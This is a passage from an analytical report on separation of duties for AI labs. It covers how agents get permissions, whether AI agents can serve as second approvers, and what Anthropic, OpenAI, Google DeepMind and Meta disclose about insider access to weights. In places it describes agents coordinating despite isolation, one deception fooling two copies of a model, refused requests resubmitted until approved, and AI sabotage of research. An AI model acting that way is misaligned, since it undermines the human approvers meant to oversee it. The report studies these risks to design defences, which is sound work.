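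u may approve c only if u ∉ `behind(x)` for every x in `all_trainers(c)` ∪ `evaluated(c)`

An agent may start other agents to help it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that these generally get a subset of the parent agent's permissions, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also proposes narrowing access at each step. Zhou and Zhang describe signed tokens that enforce this by letting a holder narrow a token's permissions before passing it on, but not widen them. The original permissions may still be poorly chosen, particularly if a language model chose them. Helper agents may also keep working after Dana cancels the task, so cancelling has to end their grants too.

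Grants for single tasks are less convenient. An agent often discovers what it needs only partway through a task, and if it needs another dataset at 2 a.m., it has to wait for Dana. That will tempt people to lend agents their own sessions. The extra work is still reasonable for systems that hold weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time.

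The lab has to enforce any of these limits outside the model. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they still allowed 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations in the test. Jing then placed a fixed set of rules between the agent and the operating system, with one separate program to carry out approved actions and another to audit them. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3 percent to 7.7 percent, but the system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. The separate roles account for only part of the improvement, because a large part came from the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what a program can access.

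### What NIST is working on

NIST is still deciding how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk in November.

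NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to build a working demonstration. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. The project will begin with agents inside an organisation, which is the lab's situation, and one proposed use case is software deployment. Booth and colleagues' list of candidate standards includes OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens, and NGAC, the attribute-based standard that Tan and colleagues analysed, but not INCITS 359. NIST also proposes separate control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

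### One person with two agents

Suppose the lab gives agents permanent roles, and Dana directs two of them. One is a Trainer and the other a Release Approver. The first agent trains checkpoint 63 and the second signs its release. If the lab checks only the agents' own accounts, they break none of its rules:

- Static separation counts the roles of each account, and each agent has only one.
- Session-based separation applies within a session, and the agents have separate sessions.
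- History-based separation bars whoever trained the checkpoint, and the second agent did not.

Dana has nevertheless trained and released a model by herself. As with a person who has two accounts, the lab can link them, treating the agents as extra accounts of everyone who directs them:

`all_roles(u)` = the roles u holds ∪ the roles of every agent u can direct

For each static constraint (rs, n), it then requires that |`all_roles(u)` ∩ rs| < n. Dana is a Trainer, so she may not direct an agent that approves releases.

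This rule becomes restrictive when many people share an agent. If the whole research team can instruct the approving agent, nobody on the team may be a Trainer. The lab therefore has to keep a short list of the people who may direct each agent that holds a sensitive role.

One agent can influence another without giving it instructions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) counts every agent that an agent can influence as part of its reach. It assumes that any channel between two agents works in both directions, because even a reply can carry instructions. Applied strictly, this would make most separation between agents impossible, since an evaluating agent has to examine what a training agent produced. A lab can reduce the influence by giving the evaluating agent the checkpoint and a test plan, but none of the training agent's notes or messages. Agents that a lab means to isolate may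 still find ways to coordinate, so separate accounts do not prove that they worked independently.

### Can an agent be the second party?

Developers have used AI in reviews for some time, though mostly to assist people. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to employees seeking access to a resource. People checked the role request and, where the policory required several approvals, the approval step too. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a slightly larger role for AI. The company used Claude to "augment" its review of routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, for example when someone made a minor update to a change that had already passed review.

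Products for customers have since moved towards automatic approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user for permission by default but appeared to use AI to review some actions. The products are closed-source, so the study could observe them only from outside.

The main argument for AI reviewers is that people cannot keep up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by an action's risk and whether anyone can undo it. An agent can read its thousandth request as closely as its first, whereas NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

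AI reviewers can also be good at finding faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, although they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. When someone asks to export weights, wrongly refusing does much less harm than wrongly approving. But the faults in that test were bugs, and a dishonest employee's request to export a checkpoint may contain no technical error.

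An AI reviewer whose attention never lapses can still decide the same case differently each time. When Jing repeated the same cases with the same models, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, the answers agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time. An agent that can resubmit a refused request may therefore eventually get it approved.

### Copies of one model are not two people

A second check is valuable because the second person is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. The chance that a fault gets through is:

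P(fault gets through) = P(writer makes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the writer made it)

Suppose a writer makes a serious error in one change out of 100. If the reviewer misses 5 percent of these errors, one change in 2,000 passes review with a serious error. If the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots and misses half, one in 200 does.

These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that the same malicious input may work on similar models. A single deception may therefore be enough to obtain both approvals from two copies of one model. Gekker and colleagues advise against making agent-to-agent review a primary safeguard, and prefer human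 review, limits built into hardware, or formal proofs that a system behaves as intended.

Using a different model helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7 percent, which still left more than 40 percent of the errors undetected. The mixed pair was also not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a more independent one.

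Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that the reviewer's ability mattered a great deal. They gave two models 116 programming problems and let a reviewer correct each solution without running it:

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

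When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three solutions and broke three others. GPT-5.5 was the more independent reviewer, but it made Claude's work worse. Newer models have overtaken both, but a lab should still avoid letting a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's work. The lab can limit the damage by allowing reviewers only to accept or reject work.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that having a different model check the work is not enough without an external specification to check it against. For exports, the lab could write down the permitted destinations and the reasons it accepts. But an ordinary program can compare a destination with a list. A colleague can also phone Dana to confirm that she sent the request, which a language model cannot establish.

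### Where the lab should still require a person

An agent should therefore not count towards the number of people that a separation rule requires. A release at the lab still takes three people, or four to cover an absence, however many agents help them. An agent works better as a compensating control that can block a request but cannot supply the required approval:

| Decision | What an agent may do | Who approves |
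|---|---|---|
| Routine code change that is easy to reverse | Review it and accept or reject it | The agent, if the automated tests also pass |
| Change to the access rules or to the export or deployment programs | Object | A person who neither wrote the change nor directed the agent that did |
| Export of weights | Object | A person other than the requester |
| Release of a model | Run tests and draft the evaluation report | Igor signs the report and Ruth signs the release |

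If an agent that can only object misses a problem, the lab is no worse off than it would be without the agent, provided that the human approver still reads the request carefully. But Ruth, the approver, may stop reading carefully once she knows that the agent has found nothing wrong, so the lab can ask for her decision before showing her the agent's.

Ruth's approval must also apply to the action that follows. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined the software that runs commercial agents. In four of the eight systems where they could test this, the action could change after somebody had approved it. They measured floods of approval requests in seven systems, and none of the seven limited them. Their design stores the proposed action, generates the approval message from the stored copy, and has the approver sign it on a phone. The system then carries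 out only the stored action, and only once. For an export at the lab, Ruth's phone would show the checkpoint's hash and the destination from the stored request instead of the agent's summary. The lab would also limit how many requests an agent could have waiting.

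## What do AI developers disclose about roles and access to weights?

Outsiders have to judge a developer's access rules from what it publishes, mostly safety policies, risk reports and an occasional engineering post. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe second approvals and time-limited access for employees who need model weights. It is much harder to find out which duties a developer separates or how many people can access the weights.

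### Anthropic's second approval

In July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. It was still introducing the controls itself, and suggested that governments could require them of the AI companies they buy from.

In October 2024 Anthropic published more detailed plans, which it called non-binding. They included several clearance levels and "granular, per-role permission sets" for sensitive material such as training techniques. Anthropic also planned to remove standing high-privilege access to the weights and give researchers tools that worked without direct access. Evaluators in the example lab work in a similar way, because they can run a checkpoint without reading the file.

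By May 2025 Anthropic was describing a working system. It had just activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. An employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. They give a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request when it is made.
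4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic also lists "role-based access with least privilege" as a control, but does not name the roles. It does not say whether someone who trains a model may also approve its release, whether the requester can choose the approver, or how long the permission lasts. It also does not say whether an approved employee can copy the weights or only use them in place.

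Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps weights, which makes copying them harder regardless of who approved it. If a lab capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days instead of 27 minutes on a fast connection. The delay would give the security team time to notice. Such limits would not stop someone from carrying out a disk. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish the rate.

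Anthropic holds several security certifications that require outside audits. Other outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but Anthropic did not publish their findings. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems could still get around those controls.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on weights. A second employee still has to approve access, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and commands to the most sensitive resources must come from approved networks. The hourly login makes users prove their identity again, which the ANSI standard never required for activating a role. An hour is still long enough to copy the weights over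 a fast connection, so this control depends on the traffic limit.

Neither document gives figures for how often approvers refuse a request. The February report has some evidence from a related task, in which employees often have to approve commands that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes to run. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious one. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention.

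### The insiders whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic's safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), narrowed the ASL-3 standard when it took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic's record of changes, an amended footnote excludes "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

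The footnote defines the two kinds of insider by their access:

| | Access to systems that process weights | Covered by ASL-3? | At the example lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insider | None, and cannot request it | Yes | Omar, the Auditor |
| Sophisticated insider | Has standing access, or can request temporary access | No | Dana, the Trainer, and Igor, the Evaluator |

An insider therefore needs no special skill to count as "sophisticated". Dana qualifies because she can request the Trainer role. The standard still covers employees who would first have to break into something, but it leaves out those whose jobs give them the most direct access to the weights, the people separation of duty is meant to restrain.

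The definition also fits administrators badly. Hilde can make someone else a Trainer, which gives her more power over the weights than Igor has. Yet she would seem to be a basic insider, because she has no access to the machines that process weights.

The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim its controls are strong enough to stop Dana. It left those controls in place, so she would still need a second person's approval.

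Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the original reasons in its changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, the company worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For automated AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

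The argument about weapons is reasonable on likelihood but weaker on consequences, because Anthropic can repair its defences against a jailbreak but cannot recall weights that a thief has published.

Critics also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and Anthropic still promises protection against organised criminals under ASL-3. It therefore has to stop an intruder who is using an employee's account, though it does not have to stop the employee. A second approver can tell the two apart by phoning the employee, but not by only reading the justification on a screen.

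In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In February 2026 it gave another reason for leaving out these two groups, writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

### Staff at the cloud providers

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose employees do not hold roles in Anthropic's access system. In late 2025 critics argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy:

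1. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Those three companies might have such teams, and a senior executive could get one into the buildings where Claude runs.
3. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine.
4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a group that it had listed as covered.

The critics complained that Anthropic promised more in the policy than it could deliver. They did not think such a theft was likely. One guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

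Anthropic employees replied publicly. One said that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Another first said that the May change had put this threat out of scope, because people at a cloud provider could also be insiders. After further questions, that employee explained that "sophisticated insiders" meant people with authorised access to the weights. Under that definition, the standard covers a technician who can reach the machine but isn't authorised to access the weights, and the employee believed that Anthropic was well protected against such a person.

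The footnote is broader than this explanation because it mentions access to "systems that process model weights". One critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. The employee could not say why Anthropic had chosen that wording.

Another participant defended the cloud companies on technical grounds. Amazon designs its servers so that none of its own staff can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. This addresses the worry about a lone technician well, but it is less convincing if the concern is the provider itself, which designs and maintains the servers and might also be able to change them.

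Anthropic requires its partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including role-based access, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. Outsiders cannot check how well each partner meets these terms. The example lab would have the same problem if it rented its machines, because Omar can audit Hilde's role assignments but not the cloud provider's.

### The August 2026 report and the current policy

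Anthropic's second risk report, which covers February to July 2026, again leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, according to a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop these insiders or the most capable state attackers. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes easier ways to misuse or copy its models.

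The report lists ten controls, including two-party approval. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six, so readers cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions. Withholding the caveats makes sense if publishing them would help someone steal the weights.

The report does disclose a serious gap in access controls, though it involved use of the models rather than access to weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

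In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, but not to any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The February report omitted the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

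Both failures would matter just as much in a system that guards weights. A list of roles does not help with people it omits. A safeguard and its log should have separate switches, for the same reason that Wen should not control the records of his own work.

The current policy, which took effect in July 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against malicious insiders is among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can do the work of a top research team, developers make a strong case that even insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not use that access to help cause a catastrophe. Those insiders would include the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. This standard goes further than two-party control, since a chief executive may be able to order two people to approve a request.

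Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped to meet them might fall behind less careful ones. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. That could expose slow sabotage, but a search that runs after a theft cannot prevent it. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether they worked.

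### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2024 account of its research infrastructure describes how employees get roles in more detail than Anthropic's documents do. A service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers listed in the policy for that resource. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains model weights, and that access expires unless somebody renews it. OpenAI also hired an outside consultancy to try to break into the research environment.

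This is recognisably role-based control with just-in-time access, but OpenAI did not explain whether the system checks a request against the roles a person already holds. Without that check, Dana could collect conflicting roles one properly approved request at a time. OpenAI's security changes in August 2026 also included a pause on some research runs, but this restricted what models could reach rather than which employees could read the weights.

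The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) described increasingly strict security levels that the company might apply as models became more dangerous, not its practice at the time. At one level, nobody outside the core research team could access the raw model on their own, with exceptions for business needs. The core team was exempt, so this rule has much the same weakness as Anthropic's footnote. In 2025, Google DeepMind replaced these levels with references to RAND's security levels, which make comparison easier but give less detail about who can do what.

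Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), only the core research team would have access to a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts would have access to a critical-risk model. Meta gave no figure for the size of either group.

### RAND's levels and the European code

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers most operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 covers their highest-priority ones. A developer that cannot stop a disgruntled Trainer therefore falls short of level 3. Anthropic's policy recommends roughly level 4 for the most dangerous models, which is much stricter than a standard that doesn't cover threats from people with access.

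RAND also advises developers to keep weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access the weights and run an insider-threat programme. Developers could easily publish the number of authorised people, or a range if they fear an exact figure would help a thief.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories to its chapter on safety and security must set a security goal that covers insider threats. They should give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and review that access at least every six months.

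The code also calls for background checks on anyone who might obtain access to the weights or to the systems that manage access. The checks would cover Hilde, who seems to fall outside Anthropic's definition. The code leaves developers to decide which duties to separate, as NIST does. Signatories send their detailed documents to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries, so the regulator may know much more than the public.

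### Disclosures by developer

In this table, "not disclosed" means that the developer's documents from the years shown, as described above, do not give the information.

| | Anthropic (2023–2026) | OpenAI (2024) | Google DeepMind (2024) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Role-based access with least privilege; names of roles not disclosed | Employees request roles through AccessManager; full list not disclosed | Core research team treated separately; roles not disclosed | Not disclosed |
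| Time limits | Access expires automatically, after a period not disclosed; hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Access expires unless renewed; period not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Second approval | Yes, for access to weights | Yes, for storage that contains weights | Planned at a higher security level, for people outside the core team | Not disclosed |
| Separation of duties | Extra review of some code changes; conflicting roles not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
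| Number of people with access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Core research team" or a small number of experts, depending on risk; figure not disclosed |
| Outside audit | Certifications, design audits and penetration tests; detailed findings not disclosed | Penetration test; detailed findings not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
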